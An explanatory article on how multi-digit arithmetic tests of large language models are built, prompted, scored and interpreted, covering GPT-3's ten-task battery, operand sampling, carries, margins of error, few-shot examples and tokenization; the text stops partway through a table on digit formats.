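# Multi-digit arithmetic as a test of large language models: how problems are built, asked, scored and interpreted

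## The GPT-3 arithmetic test and the terms needed to read it

Multi-digit arithmetic is a common test of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A tester generates addition, subtraction and multiplication problems with whole numbers of a chosen length, gives each one to the model as a written question, and counts the exactly correct answers. Testers make the test harder mostly by using longer numbers. Researchers have used versions of it since 2020, partly to compare models and partly to study whether a model that gives the right sum has worked it out or has picked up the sum, or something near it, from the text it learned from. A score alone does not show which of these happened.

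Most versions of the test derive from the one in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Readers need to know a few terms to understand its results.

### From prompt to answer

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for each unit of text that might come next. A surrounding program picks one of those units, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again, building the answer one unit at a time. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and processed 300 billion units of text during training. It was not taught arithmetic as a subject. If GPT-3 answers "What is 48 plus 76?" with 124, it does so because it computed a high probability for 124 as the continuation.

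Language models read text in units called tokens. In ordinary English, a GPT-3 token covers about 0.7 of a word on average, but models differ in how they split numbers. According to *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues, 2025), the openly available Gemma-2 and Qwen3 model families have a token for each of the ten digits and none for longer numbers, while Llama-3 and OLMo-2 have a single token for every number from 0 to 999. According to *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 splits a long number into groups of three digits from the left, with one or two digits left over at the end. So Gemma-2 receives 1053 as four tokens, while GPT-5 receives it as two, 105 and 3. GPT-3's tokenizer does not go digit by digit either, according to MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, so the digits to be added do not always appear as separate items in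 the model's input.

Brown and colleagues defined three settings by the number of solved examples, or shots, that the prompt includes before the question. The zero-shot setting has none, the one-shot setting has one, and the few-shot setting typically has between 10 and 100, because GPT-3 can take in at most 2,048 tokens at a time. In the few-shot arithmetic tests they used 50. The examples are text for the model to continue and do not change its weights, so their effect ends with that prompt. In fine-tuning, by contrast, developers change the weights by continuing to train the model on thousands of examples of one task.

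A decoding rule then picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so in principle the same prompt gives the same answer on every run. It is the usual rule for arithmetic. Jobanputra and colleagues used it for their pretrained models, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) combines it with 2,000 problems and prompts of zero or four examples, a setup very close to the GPT-3 test. For GPT-3 itself, Brown and colleagues used a slightly different rule, beam search, on tasks with free-form answers. Beam search keeps the four most probable partial answers and chooses among them at the end, so it sometimes finds an answer whose first token was only the second most probable. The two rules probably agree most of the time on answers a few tokens long.

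The test uses exact-match scoring, which gives credit only when the whole answer equals the correct one. Answering 1054 instead of 1053 scores the same as a blank.

### Adding in columns

The operands of a calculation are the numbers that go into it, and an operand's digit count is the number of decimal digits it has. The school method for adding two operands aligns them on the right and adds the digits in each column, moving from right to left. One sample problem in the GPT-3 paper is 556 plus 497. In the units column, 6 plus 7 is 13, so the 3 is written there and the 1 is carried to the tens. In the tens column, 5 plus 9 plus the carried 1 is 15, so the 5 is written and the 1 is carried to the hundreds. In the hundreds column, 5 plus 4 plus the carried 1 is 10, so the answer is 1053.

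That last column shows why carries are difficult for a language model. Its two digits add up to 9, and the carry from the tens column makes 10, which gives the answer a fourth digit. Someone adding on paper reaches this column last, with the carry already written down. Bie and colleagues note that a model answering without written working produces its digits from left to right. It must therefore write the leading digits first, even though they can depend on every column to their right.

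### The ten tasks

The GPT-3 battery has ten tasks. Brown and colleagues drew the operands for each task uniformly at random from that task's own range. The questions below are the sample prompts in the paper's appendix.

| Task | Operands from | Sample question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-digit addition | 0 to 99 | What is 98 plus 45? | 143 |
| 2-digit subtraction | 0 to 99 | What is 17 minus 14? | 3 |
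| 3-digit addition | 0 to 999 | What is 556 plus 497? | 1053 |
| 3-digit subtraction | 0 to 999 | What is 509 minus 488? | 21 |
| 4-digit addition | 0 to 9,999 | What is 9923 plus 617? | 10540 |
| 4-digit subtraction | 0 to 9,999 | What is 6209 minus 3365? | 2844 |
| 5-digit addition | 0 to 99,999 | What is 65360 plus 16204? | 81564 |
| 5-digit subtraction | 0 to 99,999 | What is 40649 minus 78746? | -38097 |
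| 2-digit multiplication | 0 to 99 | What is 95 times 45? | 4275 |
| One-digit composite | 0 to 9 | What is (2 * 4) * 6? | 48 |

Each question sits in a fixed template. "Q:" comes before it and "A:" after it, and the model's job is to continue from the "A:". The solved examples have the same form and show no working, so they invite a direct answer. Because every range starts at zero, the digit count in a task's name is a ceiling, which is how the three-digit 617 got into a four-digit problem. Subtractions can come out negative. The composite task takes three one-digit numbers and two operations, each of them plus, minus or times. (The paper's description puts the parentheses around the last two numbers and its sample prompt puts them around the first two, a small discrepancy that it does not explain.)

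Brown and colleagues generated 2,000 problems for each task and tested every model on the same set. That many problems makes the scores fairly steady, with a standard error from sampling of about 0.9 percentage points for a model whose true accuracy is 80%.

The GPT-3 team chose arithmetic because it required some computation on the spot and because the problems were unlikely to have appeared in the training text. They grouped it with other such tasks, including unscrambling words and using invented words in a sentence. Much of GPT-3's training text came from a crawl of the web, which contains many published tests. The team tried to remove passages that overlapped with its benchmarks, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. Generated problems largely avoid this overlap when the numbers are long, because there are ten billion ordered pairs of operands below 100,000.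 There are only 10,000 pairs below 100, so the protection is much weaker for numbers that small.

The other attraction is that a calculator can mark the answers. In the same paper, judging the news articles GPT-3 wrote required recruiting about 80 people for each model.

### The scores

The first three columns of figures show results for the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The last column shows few-shot results for the next largest model, which has 13 billion. All figures are percentages of problems answered exactly right.

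| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Few-shot, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-digit addition | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 55.5 |
| 2-digit subtraction | 58.0 | 86.4 | 98.9 | 52.4 |
| 3-digit addition | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.4 | 8.40 |
| 3-digit subtraction | 48.3 | 78.7 | 94.2 | 9.20 |
| 4-digit addition | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 | 0.40 |
| 4-digit subtraction | 7.5 | 14.0 | 26.8 | 0.40 |
| 5-digit addition | 0.7 | 3.5 | 9.3 | 0.05 |
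| 5-digit subtraction | 0.8 | 3.8 | 9.9 | 0.00 |
| 2-digit multiplication | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 | 7.05 |
| One-digit composite | 9.8 | 14.3 | 21.3 | 9.95 |

Accuracy falls steeply with length. With 50 examples, the full model correctly answers every two-digit sum, about four in five three-digit sums, a quarter of four-digit sums and fewer than one in ten five-digit sums. Length doesn't explain all the differences, since the composite task uses only single-digit numbers and still scores lower than four-digit addition. At three digits, subtraction beats addition by nearly 14 points, far more than the random choice of problems could produce. The gaps at four and five digits are small enough to be noise or close to it.

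On three-digit addition, the first solved example raises GPT-3's score by 31 points, and the other 49 together add 15. Brown and colleagues took this to mean that adapting to the task, or at least recognising it, is an important part of getting the sums right. In discussing the paper's limits, they left open whether the examples teach the model something new or only indicate which of the skills it learned in training the question calls for. The second explanation looks likelier for two-digit addition, where GPT-3 scores 77% with no examples.

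OpenAI trained eight models of different sizes for the paper, and arithmetic separated the largest from the rest more sharply than most tasks did. On three-digit addition in the few-shot setting, the six smallest models, with up to 6.7 billion parameters, all scored under 1%, while the 13-billion model scored 8.4% and the 175-billion model 80.4%. Brown and colleagues remarked that the 175-billion model with no examples beat every smaller model with 50. This holds on nine of the ten arithmetic tasks, and on the composite task the 13-billion model ties it. More examples did not reliably help the smaller models. The 13-billion model scored 73.0% on two-digit addition after one example, which was higher than its score after 50.

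No GPT-3 model lies between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so these figures can't show whether accuracy jumped at some point or climbed steadily across the gap. All-or-nothing marking may also make the rise look more sudden than it was. Factors other than size mattered too. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) tested an openly released model with 20 billion parameters on the same tasks. It scored 34.4% on zero-shot three-digit subtraction, compared with 1.35% for the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model and 48.3% for the full GPT-3.

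### What the authors concluded, and what has happened since

Brown and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had "reasonable proficiency at moderately complex arithmetic" in all three settings, and at least some capacity to extend to longer numbers. The second claim rests on its 9 or 10% accuracy at five digits. That score is poor, but guessing would not get one five-digit sum in ten exactly right, so something systematic must have produced it.

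"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also argued that GPT-3 was computing its answers rather than looking them up. A search of the training data had turned up very few of the test's three-digit problems, and the wrong answers often contained slips such as a forgotten carry, which the paper took as a sign that GPT-3 was attempting the calculation. The carry errors are suggestive at best, because a model that estimated each digit of the answer separately, without working through the whole sum, would also make them.

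These scores no longer show what language models can do, and they were already out of date the following year. OpenAI's *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021) reported that its base model scored 90.45% on five-digit addition, compared with 9.3% in the original paper, and noted that GPT-3 does better when the numbers contain commas. Multiplication had barely changed, at 26.24%. Much smaller models have since overtaken GPT-3 on short sums. Jobanputra and colleagues found that OLMo-2-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, adds numbers from 0 to 999 with better than 99% accuracy when given no examples, but scores only about 56% on subtraction, mainly because it leaves off minus signs.

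These results still depend on how the test is set up. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B, the 8-billion-parameter model, scored about 99% on three-digit addition, using one fixed prompt and only sums between 200 and 999. Jobanputra and colleagues averaged over five prompt wordings and rated Llama-3-8B poor at both addition and subtraction.

Tests of the strongest models now go far beyond five digits. Bie and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models, which newer ones have since replaced, on sums with operands of up to 100 digits. As the operands got longer, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Most models already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits.

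The original test is still in use. EleutherAI's *GPT-3 Arithmetic Test Dataset* packages its ten tasks with "Question:" and "Answer:" in place of "Q:" and "A:". *Moxia* (2026) reports that a rule-based solver, with no language model involved, answered all 20,000 problems correctly in an August 2026 run.

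## How the numbers are drawn and how hard the problems are

A program of a few lines can generate the GPT-3 arithmetic problems by repeatedly drawing two numbers independently, filling in the template and computing the reference answer. Later test sets use much the same procedure, but they differ in which operations they include, what they count as "three-digit", and how many problems of each kind they contain, from ten to several thousand. Two scores on "three-digit addition" can therefore come from rather different tests.

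### Choosing the operation

Drawing numbers for addition takes little care, but each of the other operations has a complication. In subtraction, independent draws put the smaller number first slightly less than half the time (49.5% in GPT-3's two-digit task and 49.95% in its three-digit task), because the two numbers are sometimes equal. A model that subtracted perfectly but never wrote a minus sign would therefore score about 50%, close to the 56% that Jobanputra and colleagues measured for OLMo-2-32B.

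In two-digit multiplication, 199 of the 10,000 possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 include the number 0, and another 197 include the number 1. About 4% of the problems therefore need no real multiplication, which matters because GPT-3 scored only 29% on this task.

Drawing both numbers at random works even less well for division. Of the 8,100 ordered pairs of numbers from 10 to 99, only 196 divide without a remainder, and in 90 of those the two numbers are equal. A designer who wants whole-number answers has to choose the divisor and the quotient first, then multiply them to get the number to divide. BIG-bench, a large collaborative collection of language-model tasks, includes only divisions without a remainder, according to *Goat* (2023), a paper about a model fine-tuned for arithmetic.

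Before GPT-3, Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues at DeepMind generated questions across school mathematics for *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (2019). They found that random expressions often came out as zero or a very large number, so for most question types they picked the answer first and then built a question that led to it.

### What "three-digit" means

GPT-3's rule allows any whole number below 10^d, so one in ten "three-digit" operands has only one or two digits, and the chance that at least one of two operands is short is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. The share is the same for four and five digits. This makes GPT-3's 9.3% on five-digit addition weaker evidence that it could add two full five-digit numbers. A model that could solve only the problems with a shorter number might score as high as 19%, and Brown and colleagues did not break the score down by the numbers'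 actual length.

BIG-bench seems to have followed the same rule in at least some tasks. MERA, a Russian benchmark that reuses several of these tasks, includes a three-digit addition prompt with the problems 106 + 71 and 700 + 20.

Other researchers draw numbers with exactly d digits, so a three-digit operand runs from 100 to 999. Bie and colleagues did this for every length from 1 to 100 digits. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) did it for lengths from 5 to 35 in steps of five. The leading digits are never zero under this rule, so the sums are slightly harder. With three-digit operands, 60% of the answers have four digits, compared with 50% under GPT-3's rule.

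A third convention pads short numbers with zeros. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) draws operands from the full range below 10^32, as in GPT-3's rule, but writes each one with 32 digits. With four-digit padding, 47 + 38 would be written as 0047 + 0038 = 00085. Padding means a model doesn't have to line up numbers of different lengths.

Some papers mix conventions. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) describes its operands as having the same digit length but gives 9999 + 0001 as an example, where 0001 is 1 padded with zeros. The 100 one-digit additions in the Arithmetic Length Generalization Dataset, hosted on Hugging Face, mistakenly use numbers from 1 to 10, and twelve of them contain a 10.

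### Repeats and reference answers

There are few distinct problems with short numbers, so random draws soon repeat. If the 2,000 two-digit additions in the GPT-3 test were drawn independently from 10,000 pairs, about 1,813 would be distinct and the rest would be repeats. Brown and colleagues do not mention removing any. In the Hugging Face set, the 100 one-digit additions contain only 59 different questions, and 2 + 2 appears five times. Under greedy decoding, a repeated question adds no evidence and gives one lucky or unlucky answer extra weight.

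Designers also have to decide whether 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 are the same problem. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* rejects a repeated pair in either order. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) aimed for 4,000 sums of each length but found only 55 one-digit sums, the number of one-digit pairs when order doesn't count. Beyond four digits or so, the choice hardly matters, because a set of 100 or even 2,000 random problems will almost never contain a repeat.

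Saxton and colleagues trained their models on 2 million questions of each type and wanted test questions that the models had probably not seen. They limited the chance of generating any particular test question to one in 100 million, so they could expect at most 2% of the test questions to have appeared in training. For a sum of two numbers, this means drawing each operand from at least 10,000 values. GPT-3's four- and five-digit tasks meet that standard. Its two-digit task does not, because each question has a one in 10,000 chance of being drawn.

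When there are few possible problems, a tester can use all of them. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested multiplication on all 81 products of two one-digit numbers (leaving out zero), all 810 of a one-digit and a two-digit number, and all 8,100 of two two-digit numbers. For larger operands they sampled without replacement, for example 3,000 of the 810,000 products of two three-digit numbers. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) scored three models on 10,000 additions, apparently every pair of numbers from 0 to 99.

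Computing the correct answer is usually easy, but rounding can cause errors. Standard floating-point numbers, the default for decimals in most software, hold about 16 significant digits, so a generator that used them for 30-digit sums would mark correct answers wrong. Python's integers avoid this problem because they are exact at any length.

### Why digit count is a rough measure of difficulty

Two random digits add up to 10 or more in 45 of 100 cases, so a three-digit sum under GPT-3's rule has no carry with probability 0.55³, or about 17%. Someone who could add each column but not carry would get those problems right. Sums with many carries are harder, even though they have the same number of digits. The table below gives the percentage of random problems at each end of this range.

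| Digit count | No carry, numbers below 10^d | No carry, exactly d digits | Carry out of every column, exactly d digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.3 | 24.4 | 29.4 |
| 3 | 16.6 | 13.4 | 16.2 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 7.4 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

In a plain random sample of sums, about half the columns produce a carry on average, so longer sums have more carries. They also have more digits to line up and more digits to write, so when accuracy falls with length, it is hard to tell which of the three is responsible.

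Limiting the size of the answer can unintentionally change the share of problems that involve a carry. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) used 500 additions in which the operands and the result were at most 99. Only the units column can carry in such a sum. If the pairs are otherwise random, about 60% have no carry, twice the share in GPT-3's two-digit task.

The usual remedy is to stratify, which means sorting problems by a feature such as the number of carries and putting a fixed number of each kind in the set. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) did this for additions of two, four and six digits. At each length its set had:

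- 16 problems with no carry
- 16 with a single isolated carry
- 16 in which a carry runs through every column
- 16 "distractors", whose digits look as if they should set off a long chain of carries but don't
- 64 random problems, balanced by number of carries

A random sample of 64 six-digit sums would contain only one or two that carry in every column, too few to say anything about them. The price of stratifying is that the overall score no longer describes random problems. An eighth of this paper's six-digit set carries in every column by design, compared with 2.7% of random sums, so its average isn't comparable with one from a GPT-3-style set unless someone reweights it. (Its four-digit set also includes 9999 + 1, although the paper defines digit length as the width of each operand.)

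Other sets control carries in different ways. *The Confidence Shortcut* adds 500 problems in each of several carry groups to a standard set of 10,000 random ones. *Addition in Four Movements* sorts three-digit sums by whether the carry comes from the units, tens or hundreds. Another dataset on Hugging Face stores each problem with near copies. For example, it stores 82 plus 38 with 82 plus 34, which differs in one digit and has no carry from the units. If a model gets 82 plus 34 right and 82 plus 38 wrong, the carry is the likely cause.

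Counting carries is still a fairly coarse way to measure difficulty. In about 19% of columns the total is 9 or 10, so an error of one can change whether a carry happens. These columns, called close carries, account for a large share of the mistakes that Bie and colleagues found.

### Operands of unequal length

Most sets pair numbers of equal length, which leaves out much ordinary arithmetic. This omission matters for multiplication because the number of single-digit products is one operand's digit count times the other's. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 single-digit products, while multiplying a one-digit number by a seven-digit number takes 7, although both answers have seven or eight digits. *Correct Choices, Failed Sequences* (2026) therefore fixes the length of the product and separates balanced problems, whose operands differ in length by at most one digit, from unbalanced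 ones, whose operands differ by at least two. It also records the carries within each row of the long multiplication, the carries in the final addition, and the number of zeros and repeated digits.

Unequal lengths reduce the number of carries in an addition problem, because once the shorter number has run out, a column can carry only if its remaining digit is 9 and a carry arrives from the right.

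Somani (2024), in an unfinished personal project, generated ten random pairs for every combination of operand lengths and used the same pairs for addition, subtraction and multiplication. Somani notes that a pair can be easy in one operation and hard in another, since 109 − 9 is much simpler than 109 × 9. Somani also asks whether ten pairs per combination are enough, and they are too few to measure accuracy reliably for a single combination.

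Bolton and colleagues found that carries matter in multiplication too. They divided their problems into those with no carry columns (such as 40 × 22), one or two, and three or more (such as 99 × 55). Accuracy fell from each group to the next at every problem size except three digits by four, which had too few carry-free problems to judge.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, measured difficulty separately for each model. They asked each model 4,000 arithmetic problems ten times each, with some randomness in token choice, and counted a problem as within the model's ability only if all ten answers were right. The set mixed simple sums with multi-digit products, remainders and long chains of additions. Qwen3-8B failed at least once on 14% of the problems, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 52%. This measure reflects everything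 that makes a problem hard for a given model, but it doesn't identify the causes, and it has to be redone for every new model.

### How many problems are enough

A test score estimates a model's accuracy from a sample of problems. If the true accuracy is p and the test has n independent problems, the score will fall within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p about 95% of the time. This margin is widest at 50% accuracy, where it is 0.98/√n.

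| Problems | Margin at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.2 points |
| 500 | 4.4 points |
| 100 | 9.8 points |
| 25 | 19.6 points |
| 10 | 31 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many problems. Bie and colleagues used 100 per length, so a dip of five or ten points at one length may be due to chance. Their main chart adds a moving average over ten lengths, which pools about 1,000 problems and cuts the margin to about 3 points. The smoothing also hides real differences between neighbouring lengths.

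The formula fails near 0% and 100%, and at exactly those scores it gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, which *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* uses for its sums, is a standard correction that avoids this. For 100 correct answers out of 100, the interval runs from 96.3% to 100%, and for 2,000 out of 2,000 it starts at 99.8%. GPT-3's perfect score on 2,000 two-digit addition problems is therefore stronger evidence than a perfect score on 100 would be.

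The difference between two models' scores includes the sampling error of both. If each model gets its own set of 100 problems and both score near 50%, their scores need to differ by about 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Giving both models the same problems helps, because neither gets an easier set and the tester can look directly at the problems where their answers differ. Testing every possible problem removes the sampling error, but only for the problem sizes and question wording that the tester used.

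### How other test sets compare

*How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced MATH 401, which covers many kinds of problem but has only 25 of each. Its 16 groups, plus a single question on Euler's identity, include powers, logarithms and trigonometry as well as the four basic operations. Whole-number additions go from "within 1,000" straight to "within 1,000,000,000,000", and multiplications from within 100 to within 100,000. The early 2023 version of ChatGPT got every smaller multiplication right and every larger one wrong, so the set doesn't show at what size in between its accuracy collapsed.

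BIG-bench is more regular, with one arithmetic subtask for each combination of operation and length. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) lists these subtasks under names such as "5_digit_addition" and "3_digit_division". MERA's *SimpleAr* copies a related BIG-bench addition task.

| Test set | Operands | Problems | Other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxton and colleagues, 2019 | Whole numbers and decimals; separate tests with larger numbers than in training | 100,000 test questions per type | Answer usually chosen first; cap on the chance of any one question |
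| Brown and colleagues, 2020 | Any whole number below 10^d, for d from 2 to 5 | 2,000 per task | Negative answers allowed |
| BIG-bench arithmetic, as described in *Goat* | Two n-digit numbers; in division, the second may be shorter | 1,000 practice and 1,000 test in MERA's copy of the addition task | Division without remainder |
| MATH 401, by Yuan and colleagues, 2023 | Ranges such as "within 100" | 25 per group | Answers to four decimal places |
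| Bie and colleagues, 2026 | Exactly d digits, for d from 1 to 100 | 100 per length | Addition only; carries left to chance |
| Bolton and colleagues, 2026 | One digit by one up to three by four | 81 to 8,100 per size | Multiplication only; every pair up to two digits by two |
| *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, 2026 | Two, four and six digits | 128 per length | Addition stratified by carries |

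The average score on any of these sets depends on its mix of problem sizes. Almost half of the 16,991 problems that Bolton and colleagues used are products of two two-digit numbers. Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, scored 56.4% overall, but 66.6% on the three smallest sizes combined and 26.5% on products of two three-digit numbers. With equal numbers of problems at each size, its overall score would have been different.

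Generated numbers are also unlike the ones people usually calculate with. *PyraMathBench* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes its arithmetic questions from existing word problems, so the numbers are those the problem writers chose. Five of the eleven models tested on these questions, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored between 95 and 97 out of 100. Such questions are closer to everyday use, but testers cannot increase the number of digits or carries until the models' scores separate.

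## How the question is written: wording, solved examples and digit tokens

After a program draws two numbers, the tester has to turn them into a question. A language model computes its probabilities from the exact text of the prompt, so a change in the wording, or even in the punctuation between digits, can change its answer to 48 + 76, even though the correct answer stays the same. Some of these changes move scores by a few points, and others raise them from almost zero to nearly 90%.

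### One sum, several prompts

| Form | Text the model receives | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | Q: What is 48 plus 76? A: | Experience of text in which a short answer follows "A:" |
| Bare equation | 48 + 76 = | Experience of written sums |
| Equation after solved examples | 15 + 85 = 100, then 65 + 12 = 77, then 48 + 76 = | The ability to continue a pattern |
| Instruction | What is 48 + 76? Write just the answer. | Training to follow instructions |

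A base model has only learned to predict the next token of ordinary text, so it continues whatever it receives. After "A:" it might write 124, but "It is 124" or another question would also be a natural continuation. The bare equation has fewer natural continuations, because little besides a number normally follows an equals sign.

The instruction form suits chat models, which developers have trained further to respond to requests. Without its second sentence, many chat models would explain the sum or work through it in steps, and the test would no longer measure direct answers. Bie and colleagues used this form with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and the other models they tested. They also tried several other prompts, but none gave significantly better accuracy. They argue that an intelligent system should not depend much on the form of a question whose intent is clear. This is a good reason not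 to keep searching for a better prompt when testing a strong chat model, but it applies less to small models and base models. Llama-3-8B's results on short sums, for example, varied widely between studies that used different prompts and problems.

Within one template, the order of the numbers can affect the score. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, tested Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, on bare equations with operands of one to eight digits. They used 1,000 problems for each of the 64 combinations of lengths. When the operands differed in length, the model scored higher with the longer operand first, and the gap widened as the numbers grew.

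The original GPT-3 problems circulate with more than one prompt. Many testers use the copy distributed by EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models. Its loading code writes out "Question:" and "Answer:" in full, replaces each blank line with a single line break, and strips any spaces from both ends of the prompt. Stripping the spaces can matter because many tokenizers, including GPT-3's, join a space to the number after it, so a prompt that ends in a space creates a split that was rare in the model's training data. The numbers and correct answers are the same in both versions, but a score on "the GPT-3 arithmetic test" can come from either prompt. A gap of a few points between two papers may therefore be due to the prompts rather than the models.

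### What solved examples do

A solved example such as 15 + 85 = 100 shows the model which operation to use and that the answer should be a bare number. It is less clear whether the example teaches the model anything about adding.

Some of the best evidence comes from *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022). The study tested GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter base model, using the template "Q: What is 24 plus 18? A:" and varying the number of solved examples. Each operation had 5,000 problems. The first operand was a common number below 100 and the second ran from 1 to 50, so the problems were a little easier than GPT-3's two-digit ones. The figures below are percentages correct, averaged over five random choices of examples.

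| Solved examples | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 88.2 | 35.9 |
| 4 | 91.4 | 39.2 |
| 8 | 89.6 | 42.9 |
| 16 | 88.6 | 40.9 |

Two solved sums cannot have taught GPT-J to add, because two sums of two-digit numbers cover at most four of the 100 possible pairs of digits. GPT-J must already have been able to add small numbers, and its 1.6% with the template alone probably shows only that the template did not lead it to write a bare answer. The multiplication results support this reading. The examples fix the format equally well there, yet accuracy stays near 40% however many the prompt contains, presumably because that is about as much multiplication as GPT-J could do.

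Later studies also found that the first few examples bring most of the gain. Sun and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2b two examples per question because adding more made only a marginal difference. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) gave GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, 90 addition problems with numbers of seven to nine digits. It scored 68.5% with one example and 75.6% with eight, a gain of about six problems. GPT-3 gained more from extra examples on three-digit sums, so they may keep helping for longer when the sums are hard for the model.

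Solved examples help less when the prompt already makes the task clear. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, gave two open models, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, 5,000 bare equations such as "147 + 255 =". Without any example, Gemma got the first digit of the answer right 97.1% of the time and Mistral 94.6%. One example raised these figures to 98.0% and 97.5%. These are first-digit scores, so they are not comparable with GPT-J's scores for whole answers. Instructions can also replace examples. Singh and Strouse tried a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of a chat, telling the model to repeat the problem, then give the answer and nothing else. It helped slightly when there were few examples, and the benefit faded by eight examples.

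This evidence suggests that on short sums the examples mostly help the model recognise the task. There is also some evidence that models learn from the prompt. When Razeghi and colleagues replaced "plus" with "#", so that only the examples revealed the operation, GPT-J did far worse, but it kept improving as examples were added, up to 16. Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 problems written with commas and example answers written without them. It followed the examples' format 13.3% of the time after one example and 98.9% after eight. In both cases the model learned a convention that the researchers had made up for the prompt. None of these studies shows a model learning to carry from a few solved sums that don't show the working.

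Examples can also give away part of the answer. Testers usually match the examples to the question in digit count, as Sun and colleagues did. Singh and Strouse also matched the length of the answer in one experiment. If eight examples each add two seven-digit numbers and get eight digits, the model has a strong hint that the next answer has eight digits too, which would mean that the leftmost column carries.

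### How tokenizers split numbers

The tokenizer splits numbers into pieces before they reach the model, and the prompt's author often never sees the split. Most tokenizers use byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text into a new token, until the vocabulary is full. This works better for words than for numbers. A frequent number such as 710 may get its own token while 711 does not, and GPT-3's tokenizer splits some four-digit numbers in different places from others.

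Most developers have since replaced these accidental splits with a fixed rule. *Right to Left Integer Tokenization* (2024) explains that most use either ten number tokens, one per digit, or 1,110, which cover every string of up to three digits. The table combines a list by Singh and Strouse with reports on other models from Bie and colleagues, Baeumel and colleagues and *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026).

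| Rule | Models |
|---|---|
| Wherever byte pair encoding happened to split | GPT-3, GPT-J, Gopher, Chinchilla, Claude 2.1 |
| One token per digit | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen, Gemini 2.5 |
| Groups of three from the left, with one or two digits left over | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama 3, Claude Opus 4.1 |

Anthropic and Google do not publish the tokenizers of Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, so Bie and colleagues used a token-counting service to work out how each model's tokenizer splits numbers. The count rose by one for every digit sent to Gemini and by one for every three digits sent to Claude.

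Grouping digits in threes reduces the number of tokens a model has to process, so training and running it takes less computation. A nine-digit number takes three tokens instead of nine. But a group's position no longer shows the place value of its digits. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes that Llama 3.1 splits 1000000 into 100, 000 and 0, whereas a person would write 1,000,000. The first token, 100, stands for 100 ten-thousands, but in an eight-digit number the first token counts hundred-thousands. Finding the token that holds the hundreds digit therefore depends on the length of the whole number. *IGC* (2025), which adds a calculator to Llama 3.1, argues that this makes the pattern much harder to learn.

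Commas change how the tokenizer splits a sum such as 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, which Singh and Strouse use as an example.

| | Plain digits | With commas |
|---|---|---|
| First operand | 830 · 208 · 0 | 8 · 302 · 080 |
| Second operand | 352 · 945 · 6 | 3 · 529 · 456 |
| Answer | 118 · 315 · 36 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

With commas, each group of the answer is the sum of the two groups above it, plus any carry. So 080 and 456 make 536, 302 and 529 make 831, and 8 and 3 make 11. Without commas, the answer's groups don't line up with those of the operands, because the answer is one digit longer. The first groups, 830 and 352, make 1182, and a carry from the next groups turns this into 1183. The first token of the answer holds only three digits, so the final 3 goes at the front of the next token, followed by 15, which comes from the next pair of groups.

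Single-digit tokens avoid this mixing, but the model still has to match up columns that are at different distances from the start of each number. Bie and colleagues found that the models with single-digit tokens tended to add misaligned operands more often overall.

### Changing how the digits are written

A tester usually cannot change a model's tokenizer, but writing the numbers differently has much the same effect. Nogueira, Jiang and Lin tested this early on in their 2021 paper, *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, by training a model rather than prompting one. They fine-tuned the 220-million-parameter version of T5, an older Google model, on sets of 1,000 addition problems such as "What is 52 plus 148?", with the numbers written in one of seven formats.

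| Format | 832 becomes | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 832 | Zero from 5 digits up |
| Spaces | 8 3 2 | Falls to zero at 15 digits |
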